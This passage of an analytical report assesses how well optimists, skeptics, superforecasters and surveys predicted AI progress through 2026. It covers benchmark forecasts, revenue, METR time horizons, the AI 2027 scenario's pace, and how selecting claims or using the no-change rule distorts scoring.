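The median forecast beat the no-change rule on six of the seven quantities, but those quantities rose so fast that almost any guess of an increase would have done the same. The rule was much more accurate on public concern, the only quantity that barely moved. Some respondents had expected job losses and safety worries to increase concern sharply.

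The starting levels also make the median look better than it was. In late December 2024, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with reported scores of about 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. If those scores are the starting levels, the no-change rule misses by about 17 points on FrontierMath and only 9 on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7. The organisers had a good reason not to count the SWE-bench Verified score, because o3 had five attempts at each problem.

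The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement gave a median so low that o3 had already exceeded it by the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards overreacted, and their median was around 10% too high. The two errors largely cancelled when the organisers pooled the answers.

Two of the outcomes are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after that date are hard to compare.

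### Why the revenue forecast was so low

The organisers told respondents that the three companies had annualised revenue of $4.7 billion. Their figure for OpenAI was from August 2024 and was months out of date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of that year.

The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of 3.4 times. The same growth from the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, cutting the error from $14.4 billion to less than $9 billion. Epoch AI judges the respondents more harshly, because many of them wrote that revenue would double or triple, and tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

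The old figure also made revenue growth look slower than it was. The survey's notes list revenue of $1.6 billion for OpenAI in December 2023 and $0.1 billion for Anthropic that September. By the old figure, revenue seemed to have grown 2.8 times from that $1.7 billion total in about a year, but it had actually grown about 3.8 times. Another year at the higher rate would have brought it to roughly $24 billion. The respondents' forecasts were too low partly because their data were old and partly because growth sped up to about 4.8 times in 2025.

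Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would be lower for a growing company. Of the 33 who explained their forecasts, only two had clearly made this mistake.

Old data may also have affected forecasts for Cybench, the benchmark where the median forecast was furthest off. The organisers gave 35% as the best score, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Epoch AI mentions other likely causes, including forecasters' belief that companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

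### Were the forecasters as sure as they should have been?

Respondents could add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and over a third did so on each question. Epoch AI counted how many of the ranges were right:

| Question | Ranges given | Share containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 146 | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 149 | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 127 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 132 | 76.5% |
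| Public concern | 111 | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 130 | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 111 | 57.7% |

Overall, about 77% of the 906 ranges contained the outcome, close to the 80% that the respondents claimed. This is a good result, and the most direct measurement of calibration for any group of optimists in this report. But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, because everyone who answered a question was predicting the same outcome. On revenue, the respondents were clearly overconfident.

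Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with people who expected them later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

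This part of the survey comes closest to a contest between optimists and skeptics. But few people in the second group were skeptics, because about four-fifths of them still expected such machines by 2040. People may also have long timelines for reasons that a benchmark can't test. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, expects human-level AI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. He could agree with an optimist about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean.

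Individual results show the same pattern. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st of 413, and two colleagues came 10th and 16th. All three are bullish, and they did worst on questions where they had expected AI to improve faster than it did. *AI 2027* also expected faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measured progress at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. The project's staff did particularly well on public concern, though Narayanan and Kapoor had faulted Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts of social effects. The project had helped to design the survey, and Eli Lifland, who decided the outcomes and the scoring method, left himself off the leaderboard.

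### Three yes-or-no questions

OpenAI used to rate the risks of its models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas. Survey respondents estimated how likely each rating was to rise by the end of 2025. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. The organisers eventually scored all three as having risen. They did not score the fourth area, persuasion, because OpenAI stopped rating it.

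The gaps between the forecasts and the outcomes are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.35. Their squares are 0.16, 0.49 and about 0.12, which average to a Brier score of about 0.26. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

Three questions are too few to show that the median was no better than a coin toss. If 60%, 30% and 65% were exactly the right odds and the outcomes were independent, all three ratings would still have risen about 12% of the time. A forecaster giving those odds would score 0.23 on average, which is only slightly better than the actual score.

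The Brier score also depends heavily on one doubtful decision. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues said they would mark the CBRN question as ambiguous, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked those risks. The final results count it as yes, apparently because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the old standard. Without that question, the score falls to 0.14. Forecasters on the website Metaculus averaged 0.146 on the AI questions that had come due in a 2018–2019 tournament, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). The questions were different, so the two groups can't be ranked, but 0.14 would be a respectable score.

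### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey. She wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts had been too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She pointed out that people usually expect the opposite, that forecasters will underestimate benchmark results and overestimate how useful AI will be.

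In January 2026 she made ten more forecasts, in five pairs. Each pair has a task that she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one that she gave about 20%. She scored them on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence (2026):

| Area | Task at 80% | Status | Task at 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | done | match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a new strategy game | not yet |
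| Logistics | organise a child's birthday party | unclear | organise a wedding for 100 guests | not yet |
| Video | make a coherent four-minute film | not yet, but on track | make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | not yet |
| Making games | make a simple two-hour story game | probably done | make an excellent text adventure or story game | not yet |
| Mathematics | solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | done | write a paper that a top journal could publish | disputed |

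A well-calibrated forecaster should miss about two of ten such forecasts. Each correct forecast here gets a Brier score of 0.04, and each miss gets 0.64. If the party and the four-minute film remain undone and the mathematics paper doesn't count, Cotra will have two misses and an average score of 0.16, which is the expected score for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. If the paper does count, she will have three misses and score 0.22. If the paper counts but AI manages the party and the film in time, she will have one miss and score 0.10. The forecasts in each pair are related, so even the final score will be weak evidence.

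The logistics tasks are the most relevant to predictions about agents, because they involve booking, spending money and dealing with other people over several weeks. Weil had promised smaller errands of the same kind for 2025. Cotra wrote that agents seemed to have every skill needed to organise a birthday party, but she hadn't seen one do it. She thought poor reliability and judgement would be a serious obstacle to planning a wedding. AI progressed much faster in mathematics than she had expected. Several systems had perfect scores at the July olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples that software could check.

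Cotra estimates that AI is reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. But she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she notes that such tasks are also easier for AI. She also left much of the scoring to two AI models, though she made the final decisions. One model rated it probable that an agent had organised a party somewhere without anyone reporting it. The other did not, and she leaned towards its answer.

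Later events suggest that some of Cotra's 2026 forecasts were too low. *AI #190*, a newsletter by thezvi, reports that OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of mathematics problems in October, which strengthens the case for counting the paper. It also puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. Cotra's median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined in December was $110 billion. Adding only the $20 billion that OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025 brings the total to $87 billion, so she may well have underestimated revenue again.

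She also expected that the longest time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, meaning that a model could do half of the programming tasks that take a skilled person 24 hours. By early March she thought this was too cautious. The forecast may be hard to score, because METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long.

### More cautious forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* tests forecasts from people who expected less of AI. The 169 participants made their forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

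Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
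| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A 2.3% forecast of something that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 0.95, almost the worst possible.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. This is partly because the experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. For example, the experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore come partly from a general optimism about technology, as well as from what they knew about AI.

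Across the 38 questions, neither group's typical member beat the no-change rule or a rule that continued the existing trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a yes-or-no forecast of no change is usually right about unlikely events. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

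These forecasts date from before ChatGPT, so the forecasters had less to go on than people answering in late 2024. But the Forecasting Research Institute found the same error in a newer panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports the panel's answers from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

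The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant five solved. Earlier models had each solved no more than one, but together they had solved three. The test's problems also change, so later scores could be lower. Still, 33% was already enough to make the 2026 forecast wrong. By spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

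Todd (2026) reaches a similar ranking for the past 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated the rate of progress most, and that AI experts were closer but still too low. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The ranking suits Todd's views, since he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he judges that his own forecasts were also too slow.

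### Do these groups represent the public optimists and skeptics?

The AI Digest respondents expected rapid progress, as the public optimists did, but most had no product to promote and no audience expecting bold claims. The survey also had no questions about whether agents would join the workforce, run errands dependably or replace programmers. A person could predict the SWE-bench score perfectly and still agree with Schmidt about programmers' jobs. The survey therefore can't show that executives were well calibrated, even though people who shared some of their expectations were.

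The superforecasters resemble the public skeptics even less. They gave low probabilities to rapid progress, whereas LeCun and Zitron said certain kinds of progress could not happen. Marcus's most successful predictions were about reliability and employment, which neither the AI Digest benchmarks nor the institute's resolved AI questions measured, so the superforecasters' errors do not conflict with his record.

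## Were both sides mostly wrong about timing?

The evidence so far only partly supports the idea that both sides were mostly wrong about timing. AI did reach some of the optimists' programming milestones late. But most of the predictions that missed their deadlines still haven't come true, and several of the skeptics' mistakes had nothing to do with dates.

### A limit on "early"

The timing hypothesis is testable only if it predicts something that might not happen. It should predict that most of the optimists' claims that didn't come true on time will do so after a limited delay, and that most of the skeptics' claims that were later overturned were right when they were made.

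Without a time limit, the claim that a prediction was only early can never be proven wrong. Someone who predicted in January 2025 that agents would run people's errands within a year could say in 2027, and again in 2035, that she was only early.

A workable limit is a delay ratio of 3, so a claim that allowed one year has to come true within three. The number is partly arbitrary, and some of the events had already happened when it was chosen. Amodei's 90% prediction would probably fail even at Anthropic with a limit of 2, but it passes with a limit of 3. The limit is therefore a fairer test of claims that are still open. It is also strict for short forecasts, since a three-month prediction that comes true after a year has a ratio of 4, but a forecaster who names a number of months is claiming to know the date that precisely.

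### Counting the claims that are still open

Unmet predictions are hard to average, because we know only that they will take longer than the time that has already passed. Leaving them out makes forecasts look less late than they are. Suppose five forecasters each allow 12 months. Two of their predictions come true, after 15 and 21 months, and the other three are still unmet after 24. The two that came true took 18 months on average, which is 1.5 times the forecast. But the median time for all five is more than 24 months, or more than twice the forecast. The median can include the unmet predictions, which statisticians call "censored", because it requires only the order of the times, not their exact lengths.

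Fourteen optimistic claims in the score tables had a definite deadline that has passed and have a verdict on at least one reading. Of the thirteen with a verdict on the narrow reading, seven came true on time, one came true late and five are still open. None of the thirteen with a verdict on the broad reading has fully come true, and their median delay ratio was already above 1.7 in October 2026.

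The only prediction that came true late is Amodei's, as measured at Anthropic. It took between 1.7 and 3 times as long as he said it would. Averaging only such completed delays would suggest that optimists' predictions take two or three times as long as stated, but that average would be based on one claim.

The open claims reach the limit on these dates:

| Claim | Reading | Limit |
|---|---|---|
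| Amodei (AI writes 90% of code) | broad | December 2025 |
| @kimmonismus (Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs) | both | September 2026 |
| Chen (next models make agents work) | broad | late 2026 |
| Benioff (a billion agents) | broad; narrow | September 2027; August 2028 |
| Altman's two claims, Weil, Amodei (PhD student), Zuckerberg (mid-level engineer) | broad | late 2027 |
| Radical Ventures (web agents go mainstream) | both | end of 2027 |
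| Amodei (AI writes essentially all code) | both | March 2028 |
| Schmidt (AI replaces most programmers) | both | April 2028 |
| Garman (most developers are not coding) | broad | June 2030 |

The first two have already failed the test. The broad reading requires at least seven of the thirteen claims to come true in time, so the hypothesis could still hold. But the claims are not independent. Those by Altman, Weil and Radical Ventures all required agents that work dependably outside programming, so if such agents appeared in 2027, several claims would come true together.

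### *AI 2027* at two-thirds speed

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. It gives a dated sequence of events, so readers can check whether real events are following the same course more slowly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that progress on its quantitative predictions for 2025 was at 65% of the predicted pace, but they judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

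A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. The delay ratio is 1 divided by the pace, so events at 65% of the pace take about 1.5 times as long. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months would take 32, so this period would start at the end of 2027. By the same arithmetic, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they put the whole period later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

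The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The average also depends on how it is calculated. A plain mean of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category instead.

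In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, a delay ratio of 1.1 to 1.4. Some of that increase may come from dropping the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, where progress had been slow. The project also reported misses. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently hasn't happened, and the survey used to track public concern about AI showed no increase.

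The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, which matters most for the qualitative predictions because they leave more room for judgement. For example, they rated a passage about agents working more like employees "fairly accurate", though they doubted that many people were giving agents instructions through Slack or Teams, as the passage described. They were stricter elsewhere, noting that one prediction was already true when they published it.

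Progress can also be slower than in *AI 2027* without being slower than Lifland, who co-wrote it, expected. His median date for an AI that could outperform the best programmers was 2030, about three years after the scenario's. The scenario was also less optimistic about 2025 than many executives were. It described agents as impressive in cherry-picked examples but, in line with Marcus's view, unreliable in practice. It also predicted that personal assistants would struggle to find users.

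The measure furthest behind schedule in February was how much AI speeds up AI research. The scenario had research reaching 1.9 times its normal speed by the end of 2026. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year before. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR's best guess was that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone would have raised the speed to roughly 1.8 times that of a year before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi judged that this put events several months ahead of the scenario.

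That is possible, but the range also includes speeds well below the scenario's. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR ruled out greater computing power, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

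### When could agents finish a day's work?

METR's time horizons show roughly when some capabilities arrived. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs each model on each task six times and fits a curve relating a task's length to the model's chance of success. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It measures a task's difficulty by how long people take, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

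METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gave a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is a 61-fold increase in 29 months, or a doubling about every five months. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR later put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in spring 2026, at 16 hours or more.

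These figures help explain why AutoGPT failed. It gave GPT-4 projects with dozens of steps when the model had only a 50% chance of finishing a task of a few minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts this task length at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, twice the figure for the best model two months earlier. So agents probably passed eight hours, a programmer's full working day, around the turn of the year, just after the "year of agents" ended. Karpathy's remark that coding agents had basically started working in December fits that date.

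The date is uncertain because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remained that could show its upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set.

We also can't infer much about whole jobs from a horizon. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers. The people METR times are new to each project, so they take longer than an employee who knows it well. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed too few people and that they weren't representative. A 50% chance of success is also far from dependable. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results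 on the rest.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had given only a 20% chance that horizons would exceed about 40 hours by the end of the year. If a working week means 40 hours, her forecast of 24 hours was too low, the opposite of the executives' error of expecting progress too soon.

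The same update found that models were weak at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Delays at the three levels

The optimists' delays look different at each level, so this table counts the narrow and broad readings separately. It leaves out Benioff's billion agents because that target was for the number of agents rather than what they would achieve.

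| Level | Readings | On time | Late | Still open | Ratios of the open ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | above 1.7 |
| Reliability and regular use | 15 | 2 | 1 | 12 | from above 1.1 to above 6 |
| Economic effect | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | from about 1.5 to above 3 |

The optimists' predictions usually came true on time if they required an agent to do something at least once, but those that required an agent to work dependably usually came true late or haven't come true yet. The two economic predictions that came true on time were both about what happened at some companies, and one was Benioff's own hiring plan.

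Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. A claim often meets the narrow reading if agents can do a task, but meets the broad reading only if people can rely on them to do it. Narrow readings are easier to meet by definition, so capability was bound to look better than reliability. METR found that capability grew several-fold in a year, while Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only a little. These results are better evidence of the gap because they come from tests that weren't designed to score these predictions.

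### Impressive early, useful late

Dwarkesh Patel said that models keep getting more impressive at the rate that people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate that long timelines people predict".

The first half of his remark is roughly right. *AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress on benchmarks than occurred, while the AI Digest respondents' forecasts were too high in some cases and too low in others.

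The second half has some support from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' real tasks without help. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models.

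Naam calculates from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long. Some of the difference comes from the people METR timed, because an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Even after dividing by ten, the benchmark estimates are three to four times too long.

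OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents' performance on real research work was roughly 14 to 18 months behind their performance on METR's tasks. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours in October 2026. On METR's tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in spring 2025, and GPT-5's was over three hours by August. The true lag may be shorter, because OpenAI's researchers know their projects and probably get more done in an hour than METR's recruits.

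A lag of that size would count against anyone who expected agents to take over office work in 2025, but it is much shorter than Karpathy's decade. It also applies only to research at an AI company. In a broader test of its own staff's work, Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

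Revenue is the main evidence against Patel. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the figure in *AI 2027*, the leading companies earned about twice what the AI Digest respondents expected, and Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. If AI had become useful only as slowly as people with long timelines predicted, sales should have fallen short of the optimists' forecasts. At least one optimistic forecast was too high, though. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a review of a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, finds revenue well behind his sketch of about $100 billion a year.

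Customers may pay for experiments they later abandon, so revenue overstates usefulness to some extent. But companies seldom increase spending this fast on something that doesn't help them. Patel's remark is wrong if "useful" means worth paying for, but much closer to right if "useful" means that an agent can do the work without someone checking it.

### Mistakes that more time would not fix

Some predictions were wrong about what would happen, or why. Schmidt predicted that AI would replace most programmers, based on how much of the code it wrote at two companies. Employers could still replace most programmers by April 2028, but his argument would still be weak, because AI can write a large share of a company's code without replacing the same share of its programmers.

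Aschenbrenner's essay contains another such error, the prediction that secret algorithms would give American companies a lasting lead. It counts as wrong on the scorecard because two Chinese models were only three to six months behind, at a fraction of the price. The mistake was about how fast competitors could catch up. His forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 is still open, and could turn out to be wrong only about the date.

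LeCun's argument about long answers was flawed because it didn't account for models correcting their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizons, attributes the growth in those horizons mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. If LeCun had predicted that models would struggle with long tasks until 2025, he would have been about right on the date, but for the wrong reason.

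Claims that something "cannot" happen are also a problem for the timing hypothesis. Kambhampati's observations of GPT-4 were right when he made them, but on the broad reading he also claimed that no language model could plan by itself. GPT-5 did so in 2025, which showed that this claim was already false in 2024, because something impossible in principle doesn't become possible a year later. The same applies to the broad reading of LeCun's claim and to Zitron's view that AI could not improve beyond its 2024 level.

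Two of the five overturned skeptical claims look like errors of timing. Taylor expected puzzles close to hers to stay unsolved through 2025, but models solved them sooner. Krishna's range for AI's share of code matched 2025 but not 2026. The other three claims don't look like timing errors, so timing explains fewer than half of these mistakes. Skeptics who mean "not for several years" can avoid such errors by saying so.

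## Could the choice of claims decide the result?

A different set of claims could change how accurate both sides look. Jessica Taylor evaluated 12 predictions about 2025, and none of the optimistic ones fully came true. In the earlier score tables, seven of thirteen optimistic claims came true on time on the narrow reading. The generous reading explains part of the difference, but the two sets also contain different claims, and neither is a random sample of what people predicted.

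### Twelve predictions about 2025

The last column of this table shows how the no-change rule would have done on each claim:

| Speaker | Prediction | Taylor's verdict | No-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | puzzles close to her word puzzle stay unsolved | false | wrong |
| teortaxesTex | a model as good as o3 runs fast in 256 GB of memory by the third quarter | false, but close | right |
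| Jack Gallagher | most developers stop using Adam, a standard training method | partly correct | half right |
| Elon Musk | AI is probably smarter than any single person | mostly false | right |
| Aidan McLau | an OpenAI model solves a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics (60%) | false | right |
| Victor Taelin | an algorithm proves theorems as well as he does | false | right |
| Marcus | no system solves more than four of the ten tasks in his bet | correct | right |
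| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code | false in the relevant sense | right |
| @kimmonismus | Manus replaces half of white-collar jobs | false | right |
| Miles Brundage | AI becomes able to cause a very serious incident | likely false | right |
| Testingthewaters | a small model that learns constantly matches GPT-4 | false | right |
| @chatgpt21 | AI scores 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test | false | right |

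Ten of the claims predicted a big change, and none was more than partly correct. Of the two skeptical claims, Marcus's held and Taylor's own failed. Taylor calls the list a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive soon. She also prefers specific claims with early dates, because she can check them sooner.

This kind of selection can make a well-informed group look foolish. Suppose 100 people follow AI closely, ten of them expect a breakthrough this year, and only those ten post their predictions. Every recorded prediction will be right if the breakthrough comes and wrong if it doesn't, even though in the second case 90% of the group expected the right outcome.

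Even public predictions may go unrecorded. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives an example from a database of AI forecasts. Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The database includes a prediction from Kurzweil, who said yes, but none from Kapor, who said no. AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys, which ask everyone the same question. The median date for human-level AI was earlier in the statements, by less than a decade.

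The best defence of Taylor's list is that it samples notable posts, and those are the predictions readers come across. It can help someone who sees a dramatic forecast on X judge how often such forecasts come true, but it can't show that people who expect rapid progress are worse forecasters. The AI Digest survey is better evidence on that point because all its respondents answered the same questions. Respondents with short timelines were about as accurate as those with long ones.

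### One speaker, several records

Amodei and Marcus also have different records depending on where their claims come from:

| Speaker | Claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Taylor's list | 0 of 1 |
| Amodei | the score tables, narrow reading | 1 of 3 on time, 1 late |
| Marcus | Taylor's list | 1 of 1 |
| Marcus | high-confidence predictions for 2025, his own count | 16 of 17 |
| Marcus | predictions for 2024, Habryka's count | 3.25 of 7 |

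An executive's whole record would probably look better than his most famous remarks, because it includes many routine predictions about products his company is about to release. Suppose 14 of his 16 routine predictions in a year come true, but only one of his four dramatic ones does. He is right 75% of the time overall, but only 25% of the time in the dramatic predictions, which are the ones people share. The same thing can happen to a skeptic whose most absolute claims go viral.

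Some optimistic claims were less dramatic. In Taylor's collection for later years, the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. If that means succeeding half the time, the prediction probably came true early, since METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released in February. Adding this claim to the list would give the optimists their first clear success.

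### The advantage of "not yet"

The no-change rule gets 10.5 of Taylor's 12 claims right, or 88%. It requires no knowledge of AI, and it would do well on many yes-or-no questions about the near future. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, about 8 of 44 questions from the website Manifold and none of ten from another site ended in "yes", so always answering "no" would have been right 85% of the time.

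Announced plans are especially easy to bet against. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that large institutions almost never carry out an announced plan within three months. Benioff allowed over a year for his billion agents, but a forecaster who knew only that he had announced a plan would still have had some reason to doubt it.

The rule does well partly because yes-or-no questions don't measure how much changed. On Humanity's Last Exam, it would have been right whether the best score in 2025 was 5% or 74%. Redwood estimates that AI's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from low single digits to about 50% by autumn 2025. Amodei's prediction of 90% was about 40 points too high, while a forecast of no change would have been more than 45 points too low. Yes-or-no scoring still gives the rule full marks and him none. This is why the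 rule could lose on six of the seven quantities in the AI Digest survey and still win easily on Taylor's list.

A skeptic's forecasts add information only where they do better than the rule. Marcus's one claim on Taylor's list doesn't, because the rule gives the same answer. His forecast that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024 was more informative because it went against expectations. So was his prediction of price wars that year, because it predicted a change. A skeptic can also be useful by explaining which part of a technology will fail and why, but a verdict of "held to its deadline" doesn't measure that.

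### Sixty-nine forecasts that were meant to be risky

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, deliberately avoids safe predictions. It argues that predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". Each edition makes about ten forecasts for the next year, and the following edition grades them. Of the forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, 69 now have grades: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% right, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

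The no-change rule scores 88% on Taylor's list but would have scored only 49% on the writers' own forecasts. Five of their 69 forecasts predicted that things would stay much as they were, such as Nvidia failing to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm. Four of those were hits and one was partial. The rule would have been right on these four and on the 23 misses, and half right on the 13 partial hits, for a total of 33.5 out of 69. The writers did modestly better, at 57%. The rule's advantage therefore depends on how dramatic the claims are.

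Choosing claims about one subject rather than another can also change the result. In a July 2026 analysis of the older forecasts, those about the industry scored 75% and those about investment scored 38%.

Readers can't easily tell in advance which forecasts are safe. *The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article about the 2025 edition, said that year's predictions "mostly seem like matters of course", and gave as an example the forecast that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales. That forecast was a miss, and the 2025 set as a whole scored 45%, the lowest since 2018. Measuring boldness fairly requires odds recorded before the outcome was known.

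### Ten claims, one belief

If ten predictions depend on one belief, they tend to come true or fail together, so they test the belief only once. The score tables include fourteen optimistic claims whose deadlines have passed, and these depend on about three beliefs. Seven required agents to be useful in many kinds of work by about 2025. Six required AI to take over much of programming. The last was Chen's claim that the next generation of models would make agents work.

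The skeptics' claims are also less independent than a simple count suggests. Marcus predicted that agents would be unreliable, that most of the ten tasks would stay unsolved and that few people would lose their jobs, but all three predictions follow largely from his view of language models.

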